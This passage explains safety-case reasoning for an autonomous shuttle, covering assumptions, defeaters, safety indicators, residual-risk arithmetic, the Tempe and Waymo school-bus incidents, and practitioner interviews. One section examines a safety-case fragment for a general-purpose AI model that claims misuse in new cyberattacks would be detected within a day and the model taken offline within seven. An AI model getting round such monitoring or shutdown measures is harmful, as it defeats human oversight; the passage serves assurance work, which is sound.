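A doubt is better stated as an assumption when the developers need something to be true and somebody else is better placed to establish it. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, describe a component that reports whether a worker is in a certain area. Its supplier can claim that the report is always correct if the incoming data are free of certain faults. The supplier does not make the device that provides the data, so it states this condition as an assumption. The manufacturer who combines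 the two devices then checks that the safety case for the data device guarantees what the component's safety case assumes. A defeater stating that the incoming data might be wrong would apply to almost any component and would give the manufacturer less to check.

Test results should also be reported with the conditions they depend on, because anyone relying on the results needs to know them. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, give the example of a system that responds to 4,602 demands without a failure. This supports 99% confidence that the system fails on fewer than 1 demand in 1,000, but only if the test oracle is perfect and the test demands are representative of actual use.

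Developers can also state an assumption and attach a doubt to it. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote argument templates for autonomous systems with machine-learning components, record the doubt that an assumption is wrong as a defeater. The shuttle's developers could assume that the hedges stay low and attach the defeater that the hedges might grow while the gardeners are away in August. Readers would see what the argument needs and how it might fail. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that combining such doubts into one measure of confidence is still a research topic, and that people often just judge whether the doubts remain significant.

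For the two-fault system, a defeater is a better choice than a stated assumption because nobody can promise that a third fault will not occur. A stated assumption is suitable when someone can promise to keep it true, for example by cutting a hedge.

### Assumptions and context in notation and standards

Many developers draw their safety cases in the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) includes an example diagram that shows GSN's main parts: goals for the claims, strategies for the reasoning and solutions for the evidence. GSN also has an oval marked A for an assumption and a box with rounded ends for context. Developers attach either one to a goal or strategy with a hollow-headed arrow. The assumption or context then applies to that goal or strategy and to the part of the argument below it.

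Readers use a context element to understand a claim. The shuttle's top goal might have one that refers to the written ODD, where readers can look up what "light rain" means. An assumption is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the hedges beside the crossings stay below 60 cm".

Developers can accidentally hide an assumption in a context element. "The site is a business park with low hedges" looks like a description, and a reviewer may not think to ask who keeps the hedges low. If the hedges grew, the goal would still be clear but the argument for it would fail, so the developers should record the low hedges as an assumption.

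It also matters where the developers attach the hedge assumption. If they attach it to the top goal, readers cannot tell which part of the argument needs it. If they attach it to the sub-claim about detecting pedestrians at crossings, an assessor can see that tall hedges affect only that sub-claim. The developers could then revise the claim to cover only a stretch of road without hedges, and the operator might keep the shuttle running there.

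UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, calls for a structured safety case and includes prompts such as "Have you considered this?" According to Wagner and Carlan, it emphasises analysing how changes to the system affect the safety case. It also defines a plan for monitoring the case, based on measurements that can reveal a false claim or assumption once vehicles are on the road. Developers who follow such a plan have to keep checking an assumption after an assessor has accepted it.

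### Limits of scope, assumptions and duties

A list headed "assumptions" often mixes three kinds of statement. Here is one of each about ice on the shuttle's route:

| Statement | Kind | Who has to make it true | What the developers need |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shuttle does not run when the air is below 4 °C | Limit of scope | The developers and the operator | Evidence that the shuttle measures the temperature and stops |
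| No ice forms on the road when the air is at 4 °C or above | Assumption about the world | Nobody | Measurements of the road's temperature |
| The maintenance team grits the road before 7 am | Duty placed on someone else | The maintenance team | The team's agreement, and a check that it does the work |

If the shuttle runs at 1 °C, it has left its ODD, and the developers never claimed that it was safe there. But ice can form when the air is at 5 °C, because on a clear night a road loses heat faster than the air above it. The shuttle is then inside its ODD and nobody has broken a rule, but the argument that it can stop in time has failed. If the maintenance team forgets to grit, the developers know who to contact, but the shuttle may already have hit a pedestrian.

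Duties are tempting because developers can assign them with so little effort. Adler and Klaes describe the order of precedence in ISO 12100, a machinery safety standard. Engineers should first design a hazard out, then add protective devices, and only then inform users about the intended use and the remaining risk. A device that detects and handles a dangerous departure from the intended use is better than a warning sign. By the same reasoning, a shuttle that measures the road's temperature is better than an email asking the maintenance team to grit the road. If the team never agreed to do so, the developers have only assumed that it will.

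Similarly, the park's owner has no duty to cut the hedges before agreeing to do so, and even then the developers are assuming that the owner will keep the agreement.

Sometimes an assumption has to become a limit on the system's scope. In another of Adler and Klaes's examples, an infrared camera detects workers by their body heat. The safety argument assumes that the heat is detectable through whatever the workers are wearing, and no other component can guarantee this, so the manufacturer might restrict the system's intended use to places where workers wear suitable clothing. A factory could meet this restriction by issuing uniforms, which would give someone there a new duty, but the business park could not issue uniforms to its visitors.

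### Four tests for an assumption

An acceptable assumption is specific, and somebody can check it. It has an owner, meaning a named person or organisation that watches it and has to act if it fails. The developers have also worked out what would happen if it were false. The table applies these tests to five assumptions about the shuttle:

| Assumption | Specific? | Can somebody check it? | Owner | Effect if false |
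|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges within 10 metres of a crossing stay below 60 cm | Yes | Yes, with a monthly measurement | The site manager | If someone steps out 4 metres ahead, the shuttle hits them at about 20 km/h |
| The wet road lets the shuttle brake at 5 metres per second squared or more | Yes | Yes, with a yearly braking test | The road contractor | At 3 metres per second squared, the shuttle needs about 12 metres to stop instead of 7 |
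| The remote assistant answers the shuttle's questions correctly | Not without an error rate | Yes, by reviewing recorded calls | The operations manager | The shuttle may drive on when it should wait |
| Nobody cycles the wrong way round the one-way loop | Yes | Yes, from the shuttle's own footage | Nobody | Not worked out |
| Pedestrians behave sensibly | No | No | Nobody | Impossible to work out |

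The first two pass. The third needs a number, since no assistant is right every time. The developers also have to consider which questions the assistant will answer, because a wrong answer about a parked van might delay the passengers by a minute, while one about a person lying in the road could kill someone.

The developers would probably discover from their first week of footage that the fourth assumption was false. They could then no longer assume it, and would have to test the shuttle with cyclists coming the wrong way or persuade the park to put up a barrier.

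The fifth assumption, that pedestrians behave sensibly, is worse than useless because the developers could say after any accident that the pedestrian had not done so, and no accident could then show that their argument was wrong. They could replace it with something they can count, for example that no more than 1 person in 10,000 steps out within 7 metres of the moving shuttle.

An assumption can pass all four tests and still be false. The tests also don't cover unwritten assumptions. Adler and Klaes think autonomous systems have many of these, because their perception and predictions depend on the limits of their sensors and on simplifications in their calculations. To swerve around a person, for instance, a robot has to predict the person's speed and direction.

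They suggest that developers use the safety case to explain how they arrived at their assumptions, perhaps through a fault tree, and to argue that the list is complete. An auditor who only checks the documents a standard requires can't examine that argument, because the reason those documents together demonstrate safety stays implicit. The argument can't prove that the list is complete, but a reviewer can at least look for gaps in how the developers compiled it.

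### What a doubtful assumption costs

Bishop and colleagues provide a formula for the cost of doubt. They consider an expert who believes, with confidence 1 − x, that a system's probability of failure on each demand is no more than y. The expert can say nothing about the remaining possibility, so they suppose the worst, that the system then fails every time. The probability of failure on a randomly chosen demand is then at most

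(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy.

The same sum works for an assumption if y is the probability of failure when the assumption is true and x is the probability that it is false. Suppose the shuttle has a 10⁻⁶ chance of a serious failure on each trip if an assumption holds, and the developers put the chance that it does not hold at 10⁻³. The total is

10⁻³ + 10⁻⁶ − 10⁻⁹ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻³.

The developers have a design that should fail once in a million trips, but doubt about one sentence limits them to claiming about one failure in a thousand. If they made the design ten times more reliable, the total failure probability per trip would only fall from 1.001 × 10⁻³ to 1.0001 × 10⁻³.

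The formula is symmetric in x and y, but people's doubts are usually much larger than the failure probabilities they want to claim. Bishop and colleagues calculate that an expert must be 99.91% confident that the true failure probability is below 10⁻⁴ to treat 10⁻³ as a safe upper limit. They call this result disappointing and unlikely to be of practical interest by itself.

There are two ways to improve it. One is to work out what happens if the assumption is false, instead of supposing the worst. Tall hedges would not make every trip end in an injury. If they made the shuttle injure somebody on 1 trip in 10,000, the total would be

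0.999 × 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁶,

which is only about 10% more than if the assumption were certain. This is the practical value of the fourth test. The developers have not become any surer about the hedges, but they can claim a failure probability roughly 900 times lower.

The other is to use the system for a while without a failure. If a false assumption made every trip fail, the developers would find out on the first trip. After many successful trips, the worst remaining possibility is a false assumption that causes failures too rarely for anyone to have seen one yet. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, an expert is 99% confident that a system fails on fewer than 0.05% of demands. Before any use, the highest failure probability consistent with that belief is about 1.05%. After 50 demands without a failure, it falls to 0.057%.

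With the shuttle's figures, their method lowers the total from 10⁻³ to about 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ after 100 successful trips and about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ after 1,000. The total never falls below the original 10⁻⁶, however long the shuttle runs, unless the developers state more of their beliefs at the outset, for example that there is some chance the system has no faults.

Successful trips support an assumption only if they are representative of later use, somebody notices every failure, and whether the assumption holds does not change afterwards. A thousand trips in April are weak evidence that hedges won't hide pedestrians in September, because the hedges keep growing. Successful trips are better evidence about something that stays the same, such as the position of a wall that might hide pedestrians.

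It is also unclear where the developers would get the 10⁻³. Bishop and colleagues say the effect of doubt about assumptions is generally harder to quantify than the effect of limited test data, and that quantifying it is likely to involve expert judgement. A doubt of 10⁻³ implies that about one in a thousand assumptions that seemed this safe would be false. Few engineers have kept a record that could support such a figure. If the true doubt were 1%, the worst-case total would be ten times higher.

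### Wrong on every trip or outside the ODD on some trips

The formula resembles the earlier calculation for time spent outside the ODD, but x now has a different meaning. Imagine two shuttle services. The first leaves its ODD on 1 trip in 1,000, at random, and always fails when it does. The second never leaves its ODD but depends on a fixed assumption that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being false. If the assumption is false, every trip fails. All other trips fail with probability 10⁻⁶. On a single trip, both services fail with probability 1.001 × 10⁻³.

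Over 1,000 trips, they are very different:

- The first service has a (1 − 0.001001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37% chance of no failure.
- The second has a 0.999 × (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.8% chance of no failure.

Bishop and colleagues warn against taking the limit for one demand and multiplying it up as if each demand were independent. If the assumption is true for one demand, it is also true for the next.

The second service is less likely to injure anyone, but its failures would come all at once. Suppose that in bad conditions either shuttle injures somebody on 1 trip in 100. Over 10,000 trips, bad conditions would then add an average of 0.1 injuries to each service. The first would make about ten trips outside its ODD, with roughly a 10% chance of an injury. The second would almost certainly cause no injuries in bad conditions, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its assumption is false, and then it would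 injure about 100 people if nobody stopped it. A company that runs the second service in fifty business parks, all on the same assumption, has fifty times as many trips at risk from one mistake.

The first company can count how often its shuttles leave the ODD, and a shuttle can often detect an exit with its sensors and stop. The second company has a single assumption, so there is no rate of false assumptions to count. If that assumption is false, the shuttle's sensors would not trigger an alarm, because the shuttle is still in daylight, in dry weather and on its route.

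On the other hand, a false assumption may be easy to correct once someone notices it. If the groundsman finds after ten trips that a hedge is too high and cuts it, the other 9,990 trips are safe. Some assumptions also fail only occasionally. If a remote assistant gives a wrong answer to one call in a thousand, for example, the risk is spread over many trips, as it is for the first service.

### Watching assumptions with safety performance indicators

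A safety performance indicator (SPI) is a measurement with a threshold that, when crossed, indicates that a claim in the safety case may be false. Wagner and Carlan distinguish SPIs from evidence, which developers generally collect before an assessment to support a claim. A braking test before launch is evidence that the shuttle can stop in 7 metres. If the developers then record how hard the shuttle brakes on every wet day, and investigate any reading below 5 metres per second squared, they are using an SPI.

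Lagging indicators directly measure harm and near-harm in operation, such as crashes, near misses and broken traffic rules, and usually relate to claims near the top of the argument. Leading indicators, such as the rates at which sensors malfunction or a perception system makes mistakes, relate to claims further down, and developers can use them to predict safety before anything goes wrong. Wagner and Carlan want developers to keep comparing these predictions with what happens, because an indicator that does not predict accidents is of little use.

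For the hedge assumption, the leading indicator would be the monthly measurement of the hedge, and the lagging indicator would be the number of times the shuttle brakes hard at a crossing. The measurement gives an earlier warning, but the hard braking would also reveal problems the developers had not thought of, such as a parked trailer that hides pedestrians. Developers need lagging indicators partly because they cannot write down all their assumptions.

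An SPI shows that an assumption is badly wrong much faster than it confirms that one is true. Suppose the developers assume that the remote assistant gets no more than 1 answer in 1,000 wrong, and a reviewer checks 100 recorded answers a week. If the real error rate is 1 in 100, the first week's sample has a 63% chance of containing a mistake. If the assistant makes no mistakes, the reviewer needs about thirty weeks of samples to confirm the assumption using the 3/n bound.

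Wagner and Carlan accept that developers will start a service with little data to support their safety performance indicators (SPIs). They require the service to meet every threshold at launch, and expect confidence to grow as the vehicles run. When an SPI shows that a claim or assumption is false, the company should diagnose the cause and then update the system or the argument. In serious cases, it may have to ground the fleet in the meantime.

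### The Tempe crash

In 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber killed a woman pushing a bicycle in Tempe. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s 2019 report on the crash shows how much the design took for granted about pedestrians and about the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary.

The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. She was not at a crosswalk, and the NTSB found that the system's design did not account for pedestrians crossing elsewhere. The software discarded her earlier positions whenever it reclassified her, so it lost track of where she was heading.

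When the software finally recognised an emergency, it waited one second before braking hard. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake suddenly. The design relied on the safety driver to deal with a real emergency during that second, but the driver was looking at a phone. Uber had also disabled the car manufacturer's automatic emergency braking while its own system was driving.

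The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and ineffective oversight of its drivers among the contributing factors. Uber had recently gone from two people to one in each test car. Its managers could have reviewed recordings of the drivers' behavior but rarely did.

The assumption that "the safety driver watches the road" is specific, and Uber had the means to check it, but managers rarely did, which was little better than having no check. Anyone who watched a road for an evening would have seen that the assumption "pedestrians cross at crosswalks" was false.

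Multiplying the probabilities of software failure and driver distraction would also have been misleading, because the more reliable the software seems, the less likely the driver is to be ready when it fails. If the software mishandled 1 pedestrian in 1,000 and the driver was distracted 1% of the time, both would fail for 1 pedestrian in 100,000 only if the failures were independent.

### Waymo and the stopped school buses

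In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped beside such a bus and then drove around it, near children who were getting off. In October the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation titled *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's cars were by then driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA considered it highly likely that there had been other incidents.

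Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. The software had long included features to keep cars from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. These features had not caused this problem until Waymo released software in August 2025 that changed how its cars predicted the behavior of other road users. After that, when a car was waiting for a school bus, the software sometimes determined that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off to get out of the way.

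The report shows how changing one part of a system can make another, unchanged part unsafe. The features for priority vehicles depended on the predictions they received, just as Adler and Klaes's worker detector depends on its incoming data. Developers who had written that dependence down would have known to recheck the features when they changed the predictions. The report does not mention a safety case, however, so it does not show that Waymo had recorded an assumption about school buses.

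Monitoring helped Waymo's engineers find the fault in October, while they were analysing an increase in the rate at which cars passed stopped school buses. Wagner and Carlan list this kind of traffic violation as a lagging indicator. Waymo installed a correction in all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It reported no collisions and 12 related citations between 25 September and 14 November.

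An indicator for this behaviour should count how often a car passes a stopped school bus as a share of the times it meets one. Dividing those citations by the distance driven would make the problem look tiny, because a car spends almost none of its miles beside a stopped school bus. At two million miles a week, the cars covered roughly 17 million miles between the middle of September and the middle of November, or about 1.5 million miles per citation.

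Schools in Austin, Texas, instead asked Waymo to limit the scope of its service. Their letter listed 19 incidents and asked that the cars not operate at the times when pupils are commonly picked up and dropped off, according to an email to Waymo from Topka, the director of the regulator's defects office. Waymo said that its software corrections were sufficient and that it would not suspend the service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

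On 12 January 2026, another Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes how the car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

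This time the car had stopped and requested help, and a person gave the wrong answer. Correcting how the software treats priority vehicles would not have prevented the incident. An indicator that tracked only the original fault would also have missed it, but a count of all the stopped buses that Waymo's cars passed would have included it.

Waymo has also restricted where or in what conditions its cars drive when it could not yet rely on them to handle other hazards. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how a car on a faster road might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. Waymo tightened the weather limits on its operations and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy, NHTSA reports. After finding that its cars could enter closed freeway construction zones and continue at speed, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it could correct the software,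 according to NHTSA.

For the school buses, it relied on the correction. On 9 November 2026, the regulator opened a new inquiry into whether that correction was adequate, because most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing it. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Those months include the summer holidays, when far fewer school buses are on the road, so the number of buses the cars met would be more informative than the number of months.

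## Weighing, accepting and rechecking residual doubts

Some doubts remain after developers have fixed what they can and restricted what they cannot, and somebody has to decide whether people should run the risk. Bloomfield and Rushby want that person to estimate the harm each doubt could cause and to watch the total.

### From a doubt to a risk

They suggest tracing each residual doubt to its consequences. Assessors ask what fault the doubt could hide, what failure that fault could cause, how often the failure would happen and how much harm it would do. Ideally, they answer for the worst case.

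At midday, the sun reflects off a glass office front into the shuttle's camera. The fault would be that the detector cannot recognise anybody in the glare, and the failure would be that the shuttle does not brake. Suppose the developers estimate that strong glare and a pedestrian in the shuttle's path coincide about once in 20,000 hours. In the worst case, the detector misses every such pedestrian and none of them jumps clear, so the shuttle seriously injures people at a rate of about 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour.

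Suppose also that the developers and the regulator have agreed on a threshold of 10⁻⁷ serious injuries per hour from residual doubts. The rate from glare is 500 times that threshold. The developers add a laser scanner, which works in glare and misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000. The rate falls to 5 × 10⁻⁹, a twentieth of the threshold. But the scanner's miss rate also needs evidence. By the 3/n rule, they would need 30,000 encounters without a miss, which would take 150 days at 200 pedestrians a day.

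The consequences of other doubts are harder to trace. Suppose the 200 dismissed alarms in the earlier example concerned the shuttle's braking software. Nobody can predict what an overlooked bug would do without knowing what it is. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the worst case, in which every dismissal was wrong. If the shuttle encountered each bug once every 10 million hours and injured somebody each time, 200 bugs would cause an injury every 50,000 hours, which is 200 times the threshold rate.

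They also suggest collecting statistics on how often reviewers make this mistake. If reviewers wrongly dismiss 1 alarm in 1,000, the developers should expect 0.2 real bugs among the 200, and a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁸ injuries per hour, which is a fifth of the threshold. Developers without such a record would do better to use a stronger analysis tool or a different type of analysis, so that fewer alarms depend on a person's judgement.

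The estimates need not be exact, provided the risk is well below the threshold. For now, Bloomfield and Rushby leave experts to judge both the risks and the threshold, and say they should document their reasoning. Barrett and colleagues point out that Assurance 2.0 requires a risk assessment but doesn't provide a method for it.

### Ten minor doubts or a hundred

Bloomfield and Rushby sort residual risks into three levels and add a fourth term for groups of them:

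- **Significant:** the doubt poses a risk above the threshold by itself. The developers must eliminate or mitigate it.
- **Minor:** the doubt is below the threshold by itself, but many like it could exceed the threshold together.
- **Negligible:** even many doubts of this kind stay below the threshold together.
- **Manageable:** a category of minor doubts whose number and combined severity the developers can keep below the threshold.

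Only negligible doubts and minor but manageable ones may remain at the final assessment. Bloomfield and Rushby say that ten minor doubts might be acceptable but not a hundred. If each of the shuttle's minor doubts added 5 × 10⁻⁹ injuries per hour, ten would add 5 × 10⁻⁸, half the threshold, and a hundred would add 5 × 10⁻⁷, five times the threshold. At that rate, the developers could accept at most twenty.

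The risks add up in this way even if the doubts share a cause, because the average number of injuries stays the same. A shared cause only makes injuries more likely to happen close together.

Here are some of the shuttle's doubts, with invented rates:

| Doubt about the shuttle | Estimated harm | Level |
|---|---|---|
| The camera misses people in reflected sunlight, and the shuttle has no other sensor | One serious injury in 20,000 hours | Significant |
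| The camera and the laser scanner both miss somebody in reflected sunlight | One in 200 million hours | Minor |
| Both brake circuits fail on the same trip | One in 100 million hours | Minor |
| Reviewers wrongly dismissed alarms about the braking software | One in 50 million hours for all 200 alarms | Minor |
| The detector takes a bollard for a pedestrian as the shuttle pulls away | A wait of a few seconds | Negligible |

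The three minor doubts add up to 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ injuries per hour, about a third of the threshold, so they are manageable. That would change if the next software release produced 2,000 alarms instead of 200, because the alarms alone would then add 2 × 10⁻⁷ injuries per hour, which exceeds the threshold.

The labels depend on how the developers divide up their doubts. A single doubt about glare that added 2 × 10⁻⁷ to the risk would be significant. If the developers recorded it separately for each of forty panes of glass, they would have forty minor doubts, and a reader checking them one by one would find nothing to object to. The prototype software Clarissa reports the number of doubts at each level, but an assessor also has to group doubts with the same source and add up their risks.

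### Two ways to combine confidence

Developers can also ask how confident they should be in the top claim, given their confidence in everything below it. Barrett and colleagues compare this confidence to the share of a weather forecaster's predictions that come true, which is a measure of the forecasting rather than the weather.

Bloomfield and Rushby offer two formulas. Let C be a claim, W its side-claim and S₁ to Sₙ its sub-claims. The product method multiplies the confidence in each:

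P(C) = P(W) × P(S₁) × … × P(Sₙ).

The other method adds up the doubts, where the doubt in a claim is one minus the confidence in it:

P(C) ≥ 1 − [(1 − P(W)) + (1 − P(S₁)) + … + (1 − P(Sₙ))].

The earlier bound on the three kinds of doubt is a sum of this type. Both formulas assume the argument is sound, meaning that C is true whenever the side-claim and all the sub-claims are true.

If two claims are each rated 90% likely to be true, multiplying the figures gives 81%, which is the exact probability that both are true if the claims are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby also defend multiplying when the claims are not independent, because an assessor who rates one claim in a sound case does so assuming the others are true. The figures are then conditional probabilities, and multiplying them is correct, but only if assessors really do rate the claims that way.

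Adding the two 10% doubts gives a confidence of at least 80%, whether or not the claims are independent. The confidence is exactly 80% if the two doubts can never both be true, and 90% if they are always true together. Barrett and colleagues mistakenly describe this bound as depending on independence, but any overlap between the doubts only raises the confidence above the bound.

Bloomfield and Rushby expect a reasonable estimate to lie between the two results, but it can also lie above both. In one of their examples, software must keep tasks separate in both time and memory, and the same operating-system kernel may enforce both kinds of separation. If the only thing that could go wrong is a faulty kernel, and the chance of that is 10%, then each claim is 90% likely to be true, and there is also a 90% chance that both are true.

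Multiplying the confidences and summing the doubts give similar results when confidence is high, but the results differ more as confidence falls. With five sub-claims and a side-claim all at 99%, both methods give 94%. At 90%, the product is 53%, while the sum of doubts gives a lower bound of only 40%.

### Seven days to take a model offline

Barrett and colleagues tried both methods on a fragment of a safety case for a general-purpose AI model. The fragment claims that if a new type of AI-enabled cyberattack appears, it will take no more than seven days to detect the attack and take the model offline. There are three sub-claims, with confidence figures that they assumed for illustration:

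| Sub-claim | Confidence given its evidence |
|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day | 0.6 |
| The company updates the safety case within five days of detection | 0.9 |
| It takes the model offline within one day of finding the top claim false | 0.8 |

If everything else were certain, the product would be 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.43, and summing the doubts would give a lower bound of 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.8 − 2 = 0.30.

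But Barrett and colleagues also allow for doubt about four side-claims. One is that the three activities follow each other without delay. The others concern the evidence, such as the claim that a test of the emergency shutdown was realistic. Including these doubts lowers the product to 0.2. Together, all the doubts add up to more than 1, so the second method gives no guarantee.

They then calculated how much confidence each component would need for 95% confidence overall. The seven components are the three ratings of evidence and the four side-claims. If all seven have the same confidence p, the product method requires p⁷ = 0.95 and the sum of doubts requires 7p − 6 = 0.95. Both give p ≈ 99.3%.

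Barrett and colleagues think this level of confidence would be extremely difficult to reach for any of the claims, given how little people understand these models. The fragment is also only a small part of a full case. By the same arithmetic, an argument with a hundred components would need about 99.95% confidence in each.

A second monitoring system could make the target easier to reach. If each system had a 0.6 chance of being good enough, and they failed independently, the chance that at least one was good enough would be 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. The product of the three sub-claims would rise from 0.43 to 0.60. However, independence would be hard to show. Barrett and colleagues note that even the three existing activities may share a budget and a team, so a staff cut could weaken all of them at once.

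### Objections to the numbers

An expert has to supply the 0.6, and another might say 0.8. Barrett and colleagues propose to make such estimates reproducible with a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, read each other's reasons and revise. Language models would replace the experts, so that an outsider could repeat the exercise and read the reasoning. However, models trained on much the same text could give similar estimates that are all wrong.

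The arithmetic also seems to put thorough arguments at a disadvantage, because every extra claim with any doubt attached lowers the total. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate the effect for an argument in which each step has four inputs and each piece of evidence or assumption at the bottom has 99% confidence. Confidence falls to 96% one level up and to below 8% after four levels, which need 256 inputs.

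They reply that a longer argument can have stronger steps. Under DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, developers of less critical software can argue directly from the program code to the high-level requirements. For more critical software, they must argue through an intermediate layer of detailed requirements. If the single step deserved 90% confidence and each of the two shorter steps 98%, the longer argument would deserve more confidence, at 96%. Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors adjust the result of any step by a factor that reflects how well the developers have justified that step. Barrett and colleagues object that these adjustments are ad hoc and subjective, and make assessments harder to compare.

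Graydon and Holloway found implausible results in twelve methods, so they concluded that such methods need further validation before anyone relies on them to decide whether to put a critical system into service. According to Barrett and colleagues' summary of that study, the inventors had usually illustrated their methods with examples and had not tested them in controlled experiments or against historical records.

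Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that the twelve methods failed because they tried to measure confidence and check the logic at the same time. In Assurance 2.0, assessors check the logic first and calculate confidence only for arguments that pass. This is a reasonable precaution, but they had not yet run their method on Graydon and Holloway's examples, and they acknowledge that they still need to confirm the claim. Checking the logic first also does not make the 0.6 more accurate.

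Bloomfield and Rushby attach little importance to the absolute values. They ask how modern aircraft can be so safe when calculations like these would give low confidence in their safety. Part of their answer is that the calculations don't account for how aircraft work. A control system recalculates its commands many times a second, so it usually corrects a small error within a few cycles, and duplicate systems mask other errors.

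As with the three-part bound, the numbers are more useful for comparisons. In the seven-day fragment, raising confidence in the monitoring from 0.6 to 0.9 would increase the product from 0.43 to 0.65, while raising confidence in the safety case updates to 1 would increase it only to 0.48. The company should therefore work on the monitoring first, and that advice would still hold if the figures were moderately wrong. Barrett and colleagues add other considerations for deciding which defeater to investigate first, such as how likely the investigation is to confirm it and how much work it would take.

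### What practitioners do

For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, three researchers at the University of Victoria in Canada interviewed 19 people with experience of real assurance cases. The researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks. Participants had worked in assurance for an average of 16 years, and nine had worked on assurance cases in the automotive industry. Two analysts independently labelled the topics in each transcript, then met to discuss their differences.

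All 19 participants used some form of review by colleagues or independent experts. Twelve used defeaters and nine used checklists. One participant's organisation had already produced safety cases for several releases of a product when it began to search for doubts systematically. It then found about 25 problems it had missed, around a dozen of which were not easy to fix.

Only two participants had used a quantitative method on a real system. Thirteen viewed such methods negatively, one viewed them positively, and the others had no opinion or gave unclear answers. Some argued that a number with no basis in reality is worse than none, because managers who trust numbers elsewhere in engineering may trust this one too. Others did not know how they would defend a figure such as 86% to a regulator, or whether an improvement from 0.82 to 0.87 should change a decision.

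Thirteen participants also mentioned the work involved as an obstacle to confidence assessment in general. One quantitative method requires four numbers for each claim at the bottom of the argument and three for each claim above. For a case with about 500 nodes, someone would have to choose 1,500 to 2,000 numbers.

The interviews record what these practitioners do and think, so they cannot show whether the quantitative methods work. Most of those with a negative opinion of the methods had never used one on a real system. The sample is small, the researchers knew many of the participants directly or indirectly, and the questions were open, so someone who did not mention checklists may still use them. Participants did value assessing confidence in general. Seventeen said it had helped their projects, and 16 thought it should be mandatory or at least recommended, but only six described using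 the results to support a decision to put a system into service.

### Who accepts the remaining risk

The developers first decide whether a doubt is tolerable. Evaluators and certifiers then review the case and decide, or recommend, whether the system may go into service. Bloomfield and Rushby expect these reviewers to understand why the system is supposed to be safe and to examine some parts in depth, but not to rebuild the argument. The exact arrangement varies between industries. Reviewers' roles also differ, so an auditor may check whether the developers followed the required process while a technical evaluator studies how the system works.

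For general-purpose AI, Barrett and colleagues expect the decision to fall to company executives, who may have little technical background. They recommend showing confidence visually where possible. Clarissa, for example, can colour each claim red, amber or green. Colours make the weak parts of an argument easy to find, but an executive also needs to know what could happen if a red claim is false.

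Bloomfield and Rushby want the assessment to end with a sentencing statement. In it, the assessor judges that the system is adequately safe, that it is unsafe, or that the case is not sufficient to tell. The assessor then explains why this judgement is sound, under headings such as these:

- what depends on the decision, and how the system works
- whether a clear line of reasoning leads from the evidence to the top claim
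- whether there is enough evidence
- which doubts the assessor has actively explored
- what evidence could prove the judgement wrong
- how the assessor has dealt with biases and fallacies.

The statement makes it harder to approve a system by just signing a form, though an assessor could still fill in each heading with a stock phrase. This is hardest to do under the heading about contrary evidence. The shuttle's assessor might write that the scanner keeps the risk from glare well below the threshold, and that this judgement would be wrong if the scanner missed more than 1 pedestrian in 10,000. The operator then knows what to measure once the shuttle is running.

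### What operation without failures adds

Confidence that a system has no dangerous fault does not by itself tell anyone how often the system will fail. Bloomfield and Rushby connect the two with a formula. If c is the confidence that there is no such fault, and p is the probability that a faulty system fails on a given trip, then the probability of failure on a trip is

(1 − c) × p.

They say that early regulators of nuclear protection systems in effect set c to zero and required enough testing to show that p was below 1 in 1,000. If the regulators had accepted 90% confidence that there was no fault, they could have supported the same failure rate with far less testing, enough to show that p was below 1 in 100.

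The probability of completing n trips without a failure is

c + (1 − c) × (1 − p)ⁿ.

Only the second term shrinks as n grows. If the shuttle's developers were 97% confident that it had no dangerous fault, it would have at least a 97% chance of never failing, however long it ran. A regulator who approved a hundred such systems should still expect about three to be faulty.

Successful operation can raise the prediction above this minimum. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a result by Strigini and Povyakalo for systems with c above 0.9. If a system has completed more than a tenth of its planned trips without a failure, its chance of completing them all is well above c, even under the most pessimistic assumption about p. After 1,000 trips without a failure, the shuttle's operator could therefore plan for a total of nearly 10,000, and if those also passed without a failure, for a total of nearly 100,000.

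Bloomfield and Rushby think this helps to explain the record of aircraft certification. Flight tests cannot show that an aircraft type will be safe for its whole working life, but they can support confidence in the first six months of operation with a small fleet. Experience from those months then supports confidence in the next six with a larger fleet.

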